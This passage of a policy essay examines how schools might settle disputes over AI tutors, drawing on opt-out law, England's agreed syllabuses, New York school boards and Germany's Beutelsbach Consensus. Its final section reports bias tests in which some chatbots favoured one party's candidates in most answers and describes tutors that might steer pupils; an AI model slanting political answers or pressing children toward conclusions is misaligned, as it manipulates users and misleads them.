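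But families do not opt out independently. Siblings attend the same school, and members of a congregation often live near each other and share lists of books. The Banner found matching lists of titles on forms from different schools. In a district with 10,000 pupils in 400 classes, a 2% opt-out rate means 200 children. They would be in about 159 classes if spread at random, but only 40 if grouped five to a class.

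Clustered opt-outs therefore leave most teachers unaffected, and a group of five is easier to supervise than five children in five rooms. But clusters may overwhelm the schools that have them. Montgomery County's board withdrew its opt-out after meeting a "small group of principals", whose schools may well have had far more requests than average.

Organised refusal can also grow quickly. In 2015 about 20% of eligible pupils in New York State refused the state's tests, and in many Long Island districts more than half did. Their parents' objections were mainly to testing and had little to do with religion. Opposition to AI tutors looks more like that movement than like the Montgomery County lawsuit.

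### The legal test and an AI tutor

The right in *Mahmoud* protects only religious beliefs. A father who thinks a chatbot will stop his daughter learning to write has no claim under it. Most of today's objections concern learning, screens, attachment and trust in companies, so the Constitution gives most objectors no right to an opt-out. A state or district can still offer them one.

A religious parent would have a better case, especially if the child is young. Suppose a seven-year-old asks a reading tutor whether a prince can marry a knight. The tutor could reply that two men can marry under American law and that some religions teach this is wrong. Or it could reply that of course he can, because love is what matters. The Education Law Association (2026) explains that the argument for an opt-out is much stronger when a school prescribes a value than when it describes a disagreement, so the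 second reply is riskier for the school.

The same tutor might give both replies on different days without being instructed to. In Montgomery County the majority did not need to see a lesson, because the board had written down what it wanted teachers to say. A tutor's nearest equivalent to that guidance is its system prompt. An instruction to affirm every family would help the parents' case, and one to describe disagreements neutrally would help the district's. If the prompt does not mention the subject, the parents would need evidence of what the tutor tells children. The evidence could come from stored conversations or from a published test in which the tutor took a side in, say, ten of 100 answers. It is unclear whether that rate would count as "a very real threat".

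An AI tutor might fail even the older test from *Mozert*, which favoured schools. The Hawkins County textbooks could not respond to pupils, and no teacher had made a pupil agree with the books. An AI tutor asks pupils questions and reacts to what they write. If it keeps pressing a child for a conclusion about abortion until the child gives one, it comes much closer to requiring the child to affirm a belief.

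Giving parents notice is even harder. Montgomery County can describe its books before each marking period because the books already exist. A district could list the topics a class will study with an AI tutor, but it cannot describe answers the tutor has not yet generated, and pupils will also ask about other topics.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote in a concurrence that schools could avoid the conflict by confining disputed material to separate units, and that a board may not escape parents' rights by weaving it through the whole curriculum. Separate units work for sex education, and in England parents can withdraw a child from religious education, which usually has its own lessons. But a tutor's manner is present in algebra as much as in history. If parents dislike the way it praises, hedges or answers a question with a question, there is no separate unit to withdraw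 their child from. Like Frost, they object to the whole thing, and the only complete remedy is to refuse the tutor altogether.

Excusing a child from an AI tutor altogether is much more work for the school than excusing them from a few lessons. If a teacher reads the disputed picture books in five lessons a year, an excused child needs five alternatives, but if a class uses a tutor three times a week for 36 weeks, the child needs 108. Parents and officials in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, faced a similar problem in 2026 in a dispute over school-issued devices. A school that sets its reading, homework and tests on a laptop has to prepare a paper version of nearly everything for a pupil who is excused from using one. The Supreme Court cited Pennsylvania as a state that allows broad opt-outs without widespread trouble, but the state rule it cited covers instruction that conflicts with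 a family's religion, so it does not help parents who are worried about screens.

Software could make narrower refusals easier. A vendor could set a child's account to pass questions about gender or religion to the teacher, so staff would not have to remember which pupils had opted out of what. The tutor would sometimes miss such a question, though. If it recognised 95% of them, a child who asked 40 in a year would still get about two answers that the parents had refused. The district would also hold a list of which families object to which subjects, and The Banner's records request shows how easily such a list can reach a reporter, even if the families' names stay private.

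### Opt-in or opt-out

Many parents never reply to school letters, so whether a school counts a missing reply as a yes or a no can matter more than anything else on the form.

In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Peter Bergman and the behavioural scientists Jessica Lasky-Fink and Todd Rogers tested how the method of enrolment affected how many parents joined a free school service. The service texted parents about missed assignments and low marks, and the experiment covered nearly 7,000 parents of pupils in Washington, D.C. When parents had to sign up online, fewer than 1% did. When they only had to reply to a text message, about 8% did. When the schools enrolled everyone and let parents leave, more than 90% stayed. School leaders who tried to predict the results greatly overestimated how many parents would sign up by themselves.

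The figures for an AI tutor would probably differ, because few parents would mind a text about missing homework. Parents who feel strongly about a tutor will act whatever the default, and a school that needs signatures can follow up with families, as it does for field trips. But requiring parents to sign up would probably still lower enrollment, and those who do sign up are not typical. In Washington, the simpler sign-up mostly attracted parents whose children were already doing well. An opt-in AI tutor could therefore miss many of the struggling pupils that districts buy it to help.

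An opt-in rule like Florida's can also create more work for teachers. If a school worked hard to get permission and 70% of parents gave it, an average class of 25 would have seven or eight children without the tutor, and almost every class would have at least one such child. Teachers would have to plan two versions of every lesson that used the tutor. Many would reasonably drop it, even though most of their pupils' parents had agreed to it.

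Neither an opt-out nor an opt-in is neutral, so a district has to decide whether it is worse to give a child a tutor that the parents would have refused or to deny one to a child whose parents would have agreed. An opt-out seems reasonable for a tutor that gives hints on fractions to twelve-year-olds, because the risk is small and the child can stop at any time. The case for an opt-in is stronger when the pupils are young or the tutor discusses religion, sex or politics. Polls suggest that most American parents would currently keep chatbots away from pupils during lessons, so a district should not treat parents' silence as agreement.

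An opt-out leaves the choice to parents. A fourteen-year-old who finds the tutor useful can lose it because a parent objects, and a pupil who dislikes it may have to keep using it if their parents don't object. During the Montgomery County dispute, a pupil asked the board to let "students like me" opt out of books that went against her religion. The Supreme Court's decision rests on the rights of parents, so it does not clearly cover a pupil whose parents have not asked for an opt-out.

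### The children who stay

When a family opts out, the tutor still answers the rest of the class in the same way. If it gives a slanted account of the Civil War or marks down pupils who write in dialect, the opt-out protects only one child. Opting out may also make the fault harder to correct, because the parents most likely to notice and complain no longer see what the tutor writes. In Hawkins County, the families who left the schools could no longer argue with teachers there about the reading books.

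Opting out also has drawbacks for the excused children. The principal of one Montgomery County school let a second-grader sit outside the classroom while his teacher read *Prince & Knight*, so he missed the rest of the lesson as well as the book. A child who does worksheets while everyone else talks to a tutor may feel punished for their parents' decision. If the class then discusses what the tutor said, the child will hear much of it anyway.

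Opt-outs can also change what the other children are taught. The National Women's Law Center's *Mahmoud v. Taylor Explainer Toolkit* (2025) was written partly to stop schools from treating the ruling as a reason for broad censorship. AI tutors make Sotomayor's fear of self-censorship more serious, because one vendor may serve thousands of schools. To avoid opt-outs, a vendor might set its tutor to avoid gender, evolution and religion everywhere. Pupils in districts where no parent had objected would get the same evasive answers, and their parents would have no form for requesting fuller ones.

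A belated opt-out may not restore trust either. Elkoshairi, a Montgomery County father, had taken his third-grade daughter out of the public schools. He told The Washington Times (2025) that he was happy with the Supreme Court's decision but still did not fully trust the school system because of how it had treated families over the previous two years.

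## Does local or shared control settle a dispute?

Shared control settled England's fights over religious education for about eighty years, but local control in New York City led to some of the most bitter school disputes in American history. An opt-out only lets a family refuse what others have chosen. Under local control a smaller community makes the choice, and under shared control several groups must make it together. How well either works depends on who votes, what they vote on and what happens when they disagree.

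### How England's churches reached agreement

In 1870 Parliament created school boards to set up schools where the churches had not provided enough places. The churches could not agree on what these schools should teach about religion. In *Agreed Syllabuses 1944-1988*, Gillard (1991) explains that each feared the others would use the lessons to win over its members. Parliament therefore passed the Cowper-Temple clause, which banned from board schools any "religious formulary which is distinctive of any particular denomination". A teacher could read the Bible with a class but could not teach the Church of England's catechism. Parents could also withdraw a child from religious lessons. Schools had to hold these lessons at the start or end of a session, so an excused child could arrive late or leave early.

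The clause excluded some teaching from schools, but nobody had decided what should replace it. In 1924 Cambridgeshire asked a committee of head teachers, clergy and academics, from the Church of England and other Protestant churches, to write a syllabus that every religious body could accept. About 300 local authorities came to use it.

The 1944 Education Act made a similar procedure compulsory. Each local council had to convene a conference of four committees, representing the Church of England, the other denominations, the teachers and the council itself. Each committee had one vote, regardless of size, and all four had to agree on a syllabus. The council could then adopt or reject the syllabus but could not amend it. If the conference failed to agree, the education minister appointed another representative body to write a syllabus, which became the official one. Parents could still withdraw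 their children, and teachers could refuse to teach the subject.

Later laws added other religions to the second committee and required a review every five years. The *Education Act 1996* still gives each committee one vote.

### What a veto changes

A veto affects what people propose, as well as what passes. Suppose a conference must decide how many of a year's 36 lessons to spend on Christianity, and each committee would accept these (invented) numbers:

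| Committee | Lessons on Christianity it would accept |
|---|---|
| Church of England | 20 to 36 |
| Other denominations and faiths | 12 to 24 |
| Teachers | 10 to 28 |
| Council | 14 to 30 |

If three votes out of four were enough, someone who wanted a lot of Christianity could propose 28 lessons on it and win without the other faiths' vote, while someone who wanted little could propose 14 and win without the Church of England's. When all four must agree, only proposals between 20 and 24 lessons can pass, so it matters much less who writes the first draft.

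If the Church of England insisted on at least 26 lessons, the conference would fail and the minister's panel would write the syllabus. The Church would therefore have a good reason to settle for 24 if it expected the panel to choose 18.

The veto protects only the groups chosen to take part. According to *The Agreed Syllabus*, the 1944 Act let each council choose which denominations "ought, having regard to the circumstances of the area, to be represented". The early conferences were Christian and produced Christian syllabuses. Middlesex's 1948 syllabus aimed to show how Christianity "offers the right relationship between God and man", and its lessons for eleven-year-olds covered the life of Christ and the history of ancient Israel.

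Smaller faiths also have less protection than the phrase "one vote each" suggests. Catholics, Methodists, Muslims, Sikhs and Jews all sit on the same committee and share its one vote, and the law sets no rule for how they decide to use it.

### Birmingham and communism

By the early 1970s many Sikh, Muslim and Hindu children attended Birmingham's schools, and the city's conference set out to write a syllabus that covered several faiths and non-religious outlooks, including communism. The conference agreed unanimously on a syllabus, but the council did not adopt it. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows in *HC Deb 18 July 1974 vol 877 cc248-9W* (1974) that a minister declined to intervene because the council and the conference were still considering the matter.

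The council accepted a later version, which members of the House of Lords attacked in March 1975. The final syllabus was four pages long, and most of the detail went into a handbook of suggestions for teachers. Lord Gisborough complained that the handbook contained 150 favourable references to communism and did not mention labour camps or the KGB (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 March 1975 vol 358 cc1171-5*, 1975). The minister replied that the religious representatives had a "built-in veto" and had chosen not to use it. The Bishop of Birmingham suggested that after four years' work any group might agree "out of despair". The chairman of the British Humanist Association thought the final syllabus favoured religion too much and preferred the 1974 version.

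The four committees could agree on the syllabus partly because, at four pages, it left so much open. The main dispute then moved to the handbook, which was only advisory. Other areas still copied the syllabus. Parker and Freathy, in *Ethnic diversity, Christian hegemony and the emergence of multi-faith religious education*, call it widely influential, though they doubt that reforms of this kind were as pluralist as their supporters believed.

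Birmingham's conference has since reached broader agreement. According to Birmingham City Council, a later syllabus won unanimous support "across all faiths and none". A humanist took part in the conference, and the syllabus covers atheism, humanism and secularism as well as nine religions, including Rastafari and Jainism.

### Peaceful but uneven

Disputes like Birmingham's reached Parliament but did not close schools. The veto may not be the only reason, because the churches were already cooperating by the 1920s, and the 1944 Act made compulsory what Cambridgeshire had done voluntarily. Churchgoing also fell, so fewer parents cared which church influenced the lessons. Families with the strongest views could often choose a church school. About a third of England's state schools have a religious character, and most of these can teach religion in their own way.

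The system has been much less successful at producing good teaching. Councils decide how much to spend on their conferences, and many spend very little. Academies, which are state schools independent of the local council, do not have to follow its syllabus. They now make up more than four-fifths of secondary schools, so local agreements no longer bind most secondary schools. Katie Freeman, who chairs the religious education teachers' association, says in RE Hubs' *Historic Day for Religious Education in England* that the current system "is not working" and calls the result a "postcode lottery".

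Humanists have had to argue for a place in religious education. In Parallel Parliament's *Religion* (2026), a minister confirmed that local syllabuses may include humanism, which also means a local conference can leave it out. In 2023 the High Court ruled that Kent's council had acted unlawfully by refusing a humanist full membership of its advisory council on religious education.

In November 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended bringing religious education into the national curriculum. Ministers accepted on condition that the groups involved could agree. Whittaker reports in *RE will form part of national curriculum after ‘consensus’ reached* that ministers announced an agreement in July 2026. The Church of England, the Catholic Education Service, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Sikh bodies, Humanists UK and school leaders' associations had contributed to the draft.

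The draft appeared on 30 November in the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026). Consultation runs until 7 February 2027, and teaching should begin in September 2028. Humanists UK's *Humanists champion 'historic' plan to teach humanism alongside religions* (2026) welcomes the equal treatment of humanism and the major religions. In Hyphen's *Muslim education leaders back plans for national religious education curriculum* (2026), Sara Saigol of the Islamic Society of Britain says the subject would gain protected time and teacher training. Even the national association of the local advisory councils, whose members could lose influence, welcomed the draft. The Catholic Education Service also welcomed it, and pointed out in ICN's *CES welcomes government proposal for RE to join national curriculum* that nothing would change in Catholic schools.

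These groups are giving up local control but keeping much of their shared control, because the government made their agreement a condition of going ahead. But no law gives them a veto over later versions of the national curriculum, so a future minister could revise it without them.

### Ocean Hill–Brownsville

In 1967, New York City's central Board of Education let three neighbourhoods try running their own schools, with support from the Ford Foundation. One was Ocean Hill–Brownsville, a poor and mostly black and Puerto Rican part of Brooklyn. Its residents elected a governing board, but the city never clearly settled how much power that board had over staff.

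In May 1968 the governing board ordered 19 teachers and administrators, nearly all of them white, to leave its schools, saying they were undermining the experiment. The teachers' union replied that the board had denied them a fair hearing. The union struck three times that autumn and closed most of the city's schools for a total of 36 days, affecting about a million pupils. Many of the teachers were Jewish, and the two sides accused each other of racism and antisemitism. The strikes ended in November, when the state put a trustee in charge of the district.

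Black parents wanted schools that took their children seriously, and some wanted more black teachers and black history. The union wanted job security. Few people on the picket lines were arguing about textbooks. Control over the staff affected what both sides wanted, and each side thought it already had the right to decide.

### The Rainbow Curriculum

In 1969 the state legislature divided the city into about thirty community districts. Each elected a nine-member board to run its elementary and middle schools, while the central board kept the high schools and set citywide policy. Turnout among eligible voters was about 15% in the first elections in 1970 and had fallen to about 5% by 1996. Small groups such as churches, unions and political clubs could therefore win seats by getting their own members to vote.

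The two levels clashed over *Children of the Rainbow*, a 443-page guide that the central board produced in 1991 after a series of hate crimes. It gave first-grade teachers ideas for lessons on the city's many cultures. A few passages encouraged teachers to speak respectfully of families with gay parents, and the reading list included *Heather Has Two Mommies*. The guide was optional, and few teachers used it.

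In September 1992 Mary Cummins, president of the community board for District 24 in Queens, wrote to parents attacking the guide for treating gay couples as a family like any other. Her board rejected the whole guide, while four other boards, in Brooklyn, the Bronx and Staten Island, rejected only its references to homosexuality. The schools chancellor, Joseph Fernandez, offered revisions, but District 24 would not propose an alternative. Fernandez suspended its board in December, and the central board soon reinstated it. In February 1993 the central board voted four to three not to renew his contract. The guide became an issue in that spring's community board elections.

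Local control allowed a compromise in the four districts that objected only to certain passages, since their teachers could use the other lessons. But a lesbian couple in District 24 had no more say than any other two voters, and their opponents controlled the board. New York's boards decided by majority, so the citywide argument continued within districts, where one side could win outright. In England, by contrast, a group with its own committee can block a syllabus it finds intolerable.

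In 2002 the New York State legislature gave Mayor Michael Bloomberg control of New York City's schools. The main reasons were poor results and the patronage and corruption on some community boards. Curriculum disputes were a minor factor. Parent councils with limited powers replaced the boards. Central control also let the chancellor pause AI in every district at once in 2026.

### Local choice with money attached

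Texas offers local choice in a different form. In November 2024 its State Board of Education voted eight to seven to approve Bluebonnet, a set of lessons the state education agency had produced. The elementary school reading lessons draw on the Bible more than on other religious texts. Kindergartners learn about the Golden Rule partly through the Sermon on the Mount, and fifth-graders read about the Last Supper when they study Leonardo da Vinci's painting. Supporters say children need these stories to understand Western literature and art, while critics say the lessons favour Christianity.

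Districts can refuse the lessons, but the state pays them up to $40 per pupil a year for materials on its approved list, and up to $20 more for printing lessons that the state owns, such as Bluebonnet. A district with 10,000 pupils could receive $600,000 a year if it chose Bluebonnet and $400,000 if it chose a commercial programme from the list. The extra $200,000 covers printing, so it is not purely a gain, but the state's lessons are also free to download.

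By the summer of 2025, more than 300 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter schools, about a quarter, had signalled that they would use the Bluebonnet reading lessons. The figure doesn't measure how many communities wanted Bible stories in reading class, because some boards may have chosen the lessons to save money or because they came ready to use. Letting districts choose may still have reduced conflict at the state level, since a district that disliked the lessons could ignore them. But a Jewish or atheist family in a district that adopted them would have to rely on an opt-out.

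### When shared control holds

England and New York differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. New York's dispute in 1968 was also about race and jobs, in a city where many black parents had given up waiting for integration. Still, some differences in the design of the two systems probably mattered.

England's committees only wrote a syllabus for one subject. They did not hire or dismiss anyone, so no teacher's job depended on the vote. They also knew in advance what would happen if they failed to agree. New York's local and central boards had overlapping powers and no agreed way to break a deadlock, so the dispute was fought through suspensions, strikes and elections.

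English parents who disliked the result could withdraw their child or, in many places, choose a church school. Families in Ocean Hill–Brownsville had few alternatives, as did the teachers who were told to leave. Shared control seems to work better when people can refuse the result, because less depends on each vote.

The committee's membership also matters. Kanawha County's advisory council had no members from the rural communities that later revolted. The four English committees would have had the same problem if the main objectors in 1948 had been, say, Muslim parents.

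### Who would vote on an AI tutor

American districts could not copy the English committees exactly. In *Larkin v. Grendel's Den* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that let churches veto liquor licences for nearby premises, because it gave a government power to religious bodies. A church probably could not hold a formal veto over a public school's AI tutor either. Parents, teachers and pupils could hold the votes instead, and some of the parents would be religious.

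Splitting parents into many groups, each with its own veto, would make agreement difficult. If each of four groups had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decided independently, all four would accept it about 66% of the time. With twelve groups, the chance would fall to about 28%. These figures are too pessimistic because real groups negotiate, but they help explain why England puts so many faiths on one committee.

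One vote for all parents would hide disagreements among them, however. Bellwether quotes Maya Martin Cadogan, who runs a parents' organisation in Washington, D.C., as saying that calls for fewer screens feel remote to many black and lower-income families, who are still trying to get reliable devices and internet access. It also cites a January 2026 survey in which women viewed AI more negatively than men did (net scores of −26 and +10). A committee of whichever parents can attend evening meetings could easily give a misleading picture of the district. Choosing some parents by lot from the enrolment list and paying for childcare would help.

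The four main decisions about a tutor probably need different rules. One possible arrangement is:

| Decision | Who votes | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renewing the tutor | The elected school board, after hearing from the committee | The district does not buy it |
| General instructions, such as when to withhold answers | The committee, by majority | Each teacher chooses between the vendor's settings |
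| Instructions on contested topics | The committee, with a veto for each group | The tutor follows state standards, or refers the pupil to the teacher if the standards are silent |
| Updates | District staff test each one, and the committee votes if the answers have changed noticeably | The old version stays, or the tutor stops discussing the affected topics |

The school board should keep the decision to buy, because its members answer to voters and control the budget. But it still has to take the committee's view on buying into account. Many of today's protesters object to any chatbot in class, and a committee that could only adjust the chatbot's instructions couldn't address that objection.

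The rule for deadlock matters most on contested topics. If the tutor stayed silent whenever the committee failed to agree, a group that wanted no discussion of evolution could get its way by rejecting every draft. England avoids this problem because a veto there leads to a syllabus written by someone else. If the tutor instead followed the state's science standards in a deadlock, which normally include evolution, the same group would do better to negotiate over wording, such as how the tutor should respond when a pupil mentions the Bible.

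Groups that unanimously accept an instruction may still disagree about the answers it produces. Four groups might all accept "discuss abortion respectfully and do not take a side" because it leaves the details open, as Birmingham's four-page syllabus did. The tutor's replies would then supply the kind of detail that Birmingham put in its handbook. The committee should therefore read test answers before it votes, and it could approve a few as examples of what the instruction means.

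Updates are the hardest part to fit into this system. Birmingham's conference took about four years to produce a syllabus. A vendor that altered its tutor once a month would make 48 changes in that time, too many for volunteers to debate one by one. A contract could hold the tutor at one version for the school year, except for urgent safety fixes, so that the committee had one main review each summer. Pupils might then miss useful improvements, and some developers withdraw old models on their own schedule.

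### What districts do now

No arrangement in the Bellwether report comes close to this. Its most developed example is the Anaheim Union High School District in California. A grand jury, which in California also reviews local government, had criticised the county's districts for approaching AI unevenly. Partly in response, Anaheim added parents and pupils to its AI work group. District leaders showed families a draft framework and asked what it was missing and what they feared.

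Anaheim also ran an exercise in which parents, staff and pupils sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. In one case, a person asked AI to explain a medical test result before seeing a doctor. Some chose green because the tool could help people who have little access to medical advice or translation, and others chose red because of privacy. After talking, the group suggested using the AI but leaving out personal details. The same exercise could work for a tutor's answers about religion or war, since a committee will find specific answers easier to judge than a page of principles.

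Bellwether describes this as consultation and feedback, with no binding vote for parents on purchases, system prompts or updates. Parents in other examples have less say. In Washington, D.C., the city's education superintendent told parents in an hour-long online chat that she was writing rules on AI and wanted their views. Most parents are heard later in the process than that, but she did not have to act on their views. Charlotte-Mecklenburg and Los Angeles also have committees on AI.

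Advisory seats do not prevent protest. Brendan Bouffard sat on the technology advisory group in Bend and later campaigned against the district's chatbot. Kanawha's parents found in 1975 that officials could overrule their new selection committee. A district that wants the benefits of shared control has to promise in advance to follow the committee on some decisions, even if the law leaves the final vote with the school board. It could copy the English rule and promise to accept or reject the committee's text without rewriting it.

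Bellwether recommends giving parents more say when the stakes are higher, such as when pupils use a tool directly or when it affects special education or mental health. This is sensible, because few parents want to vote on software that helps a secretary draft letters. But the recommendation leaves the district to judge the stakes, and parents may want to discuss a mathematics tutor that officials regard as routine.

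Many districts also lack the expertise to run such a committee. A RAND survey cited by Bellwether found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers in generative AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. Training teachers to use a chatbot is much easier than checking whether an update has changed how it discusses immigration. Nearly half of American districts have fewer than 1,000 pupils, and in some of them the person who manages the software also teaches.

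English councils often dealt with the same shortage by borrowing syllabuses. The minister who answered questions about Birmingham in 1974 said that many authorities had used the procedure in the 1944 Act to adopt one of a small number of recent syllabuses. Similarly, a few districts with money and staff, or a state university, could write instructions for how an AI tutor handles contested topics, test them and publish the results. A small district's committee could then accept or reject the instructions in a few evenings. The district would have to use the same tutor and model version, or it could learn little from the published tests about what its own pupils would see.

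## Can a rule of balanced teaching settle a dispute?

People who cannot agree on a political question can sometimes agree on how schools should teach it. West German educators did this in 1976, after years of fighting over civics lessons, and their rule has lasted half a century without becoming law. This approach works less well when people disagree about which questions are open to debate.

### From Hesse to Beutelsbach

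In 1972 the Social Democratic government of Hesse issued guidelines that merged history, geography and civics into one subject and encouraged pupils to question who held power in society. The Christian Democrats, the main conservative party, saw Marxism in them, and parents' groups campaigned against them. The Christian Democrats became the largest party in Hesse's 1974 election. The governing coalition stayed in power, but Ludwig von Friedeburg, the education minister behind the guidelines, left office soon afterwards. There was a similar dispute in North Rhine-Westphalia, also governed by Social Democrats.

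Horst (2026), in *Rotlicht*, a column in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, recalls that conservatives also feared left-wing trainee teachers would soon have classes of their own. Horst complains that left-wing ideas in lessons counted as propaganda, while the state's own civics counted as teaching values.

In autumn 1976, Baden-Württemberg's agency for civic education invited experts from the rival camps to Beutelsbach, near Stuttgart. They passed no resolution, but Hans-Georg Wehling, who worked for the agency, wrote up the points on which he thought they agreed and published them in 1977 under a title that ended in a question mark. Bürger & Staat's *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026), an anniversary issue of the agency's magazine, reprints his three principles.

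The first principle forbids teachers to overwhelm pupils. They may not catch pupils off guard, by any means, to win them over to a desired opinion, because that stops pupils from forming their own judgement. Wehling saw this as the line between political education and indoctrination.

The second principle requires teachers to present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. Wehling asked whether they should also make a special effort to present views that their pupils would not meet at home. He thought a teacher's own opinion mattered fairly little as long as the class heard opposing views.

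The third principle is that pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence that situation to suit those interests.

Maike Hausen and Robby Geyer, who give the agency's account in the anniversary issue, write that the principles were neither a formal decision nor an undisputed consensus at first. They credit the principles' later success to a widespread need for a workable common basis. Wehling had also aimed for a minimum that everyone could accept, and his principles are short enough for a trainee teacher to remember. Ministries gradually wrote them into curricula and guidance.

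Party politics probably helped too. Each big party governed some states and was in opposition in others, so a rule that restrained every teacher protected each party's supporters in the states it didn't govern. But the Social Democrats had already lost votes over the Hesse guidelines, and the quarrel might have faded without the Beutelsbach consensus.

### The reporting portals

In September 2018 the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) opened an online portal in Hamburg where pupils and parents could report teachers who broke "neutrality". AfD groups in several other states followed. The party appealed to the Beutelsbach Consensus, while teachers' unions and education ministers accused the party of encouraging pupils to inform on their teachers. In 2019 the data protection commissioner in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern banned the portal there because it collected information about teachers'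 political opinions.

The consensus does not require teachers to be neutral. A teacher may tell a class how she votes, as long as she does not press pupils to agree and gives the other parties a fair hearing. In the anniversary issue, Jana Sämann calls the neutrality requirement "supposed".

The AfD still has a point about the second principle. It won about a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election, so its positions on immigration are controversial, and a lesson on immigration that left them out would break the rule. But German schools also have a legal duty to teach the values of the constitution, so a teacher cannot treat the equal dignity of citizens as an open question just because a party's supporters doubt it. News4teachers' *Wie umgehen mit extremen Positionen im Unterricht?* (2026) reports that many teachers are unsure how to handle extreme positions in class. Saxony-Anhalt's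 education minister wants teachers to oppose extremism clearly, but would invite the AfD if he were a principal, according to News4teachers' *Bildungsminister für breite Diskussionen* (2026).

The AfD now has more power than it had in 2018. In Saxony-Anhalt its lead candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, planned to seek election as state premier in December 2026, and the federal education minister warned that the party wanted to change schools radically (News4teachers' *Bundesbildungsministerin warnt vor radikalem Umbau der Schulen durch die AfD* (2026)). A party that runs an education ministry can write the guidelines itself, so it does not need a portal. The consensus has survived partly because successive ministers wanted to keep it, and a new minister might not.

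### One open question and one settled one

German schools already use chatbots through platforms such as fobizz, a commercial product, and telli, which the states provide. Vodafone Stiftung's *KI in der Bildung* (2026) names both and a planned system called AIS. In the anniversary issue, Inken Heldt's *Wenn Algorithmen mitreden* ("When algorithms join the conversation") considers the consensus in the age of AI.

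Suppose a sixteen-year-old in Leipzig asks a tutor whether Germany should bring back compulsory military service, which it suspended in 2011. Since January 2026, men turning 18 have had to fill in a questionnaire about their willingness to serve. The pupil's question is open, and the answer could affect them within two years.

Under the first principle, the tutor should not steer the pupil. Stating an opinion would be a mild problem. Asking a string of leading questions ("Don't you think everyone owes their country something?") or giving warmer praise to paragraphs that lean one way would be worse. The second principle requires the tutor to present the main arguments, including those about the threat from Russia, the shortage of volunteers, personal freedom, the cost to young people's careers and whether women should serve too. It also requires the tutor to mention the option of a year's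 civilian service for everyone, which a simple list of points for and against would probably omit.

Wehling's suggestion about unfamiliar views is harder for an AI tutor to follow. A good teacher knows that one pupil's father is an army officer and that another's parents are pacifists. An AI tutor could know this only by storing sensitive information about families. It could instead ask what the pupil thinks and offer the strongest arguments on the other side.

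A tutor that only listed the arguments would seem neutral to many people but would break the third principle. The tutor should also help the pupil work out what each proposal would mean for someone born in 2010 and how to influence the decision, for instance by writing to a member of parliament or joining a demonstration. Some American parents would call that help activism.

The same pupil might ask whether humans are causing climate change. The question is settled among climate scientists. The United Nations' climate panel concluded in 2021 that human activity had caused about 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, essentially all of the observed warming. But the AfD disputes that humans are the main cause, so the question is controversial in politics. Wehling's phrase "in scholarship and politics" does not make clear whether controversy in only one of the two is enough for the rule to apply.

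The sensible reading of the balance rule is that the tutor should state the cause of global warming plainly and treat policies such as nuclear power, heat pumps and speed limits as open questions. If the pupil replies that his father blames the sun, the tutor can explain that satellite measurements since 1978 show no rise in the sun's output to match the warming. This corrects the mistake without overwhelming the pupil, because he can check the evidence. Giving the father's theory equal space would be false balance and would leave the pupil less able to judge the policies.

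### How developers test for balance

Developers usually test political balance with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing sides so that graders can compare the answers. One prompt might request an essay on why Republican health policy is better, and the other an essay on why Democratic health policy is better. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. Another model grades each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and checks whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model being tested refuses.

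In a November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also reports that OpenAI's own tests had found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Anthropic has since reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. These figures are for the model without Anthropic's standard instructions, which makes them more relevant to AI tutors, because tutor vendors write their own instructions. Vendors that rent Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards on political balance.

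For a school, the test's main weakness is that it compares answers given to different people. Suppose one pupil asks for an essay in favour of conscription and a classmate asks for one against. A tutor that writes two equally strong essays, neither mentioning the other side, gets full marks for even-handedness, but each pupil has read only one side. The score for acknowledging opposing views is closer to the Beutelsbach rule, and in 2025 it was much lower. Opus 4.1 had the highest, at 46%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 35%. A school should ask vendors for this score.

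The grading is also imperfect. Human graders agreed on even-handedness only 85% of the time. Different AI graders agreed on at least 92% of pairs, but they may make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The test also covers only one reply at a time. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures subtler bias by asking a model to praise and to criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and comparing the tone of the answers as well as their helpfulness.

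Different tests can give the same company's models very different results:

| What the models had to do | OpenAI's GPT | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Help opposing sides with the same American political request (2025) | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Write analyses, opinion pieces and posts on 107 Swedish political issues (2026) | Mostly neutral, balanced texts | Stood out on migration, crime and gender |
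| Name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, without hedging (2026) | Picked the Democrat in 97% of answers | Picked the Republican in 92% of answers |

The Swedish results come from Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), and the American election results from a study summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The tests used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the contrast. But a model can also write equally good essays for both sides and still strongly favour one side when a user demands a single name. OpenAI replied that the election test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is somewhat reassuring for a pupil at home, but less so for a school, because tutoring vendors typically build on the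 developer interface.

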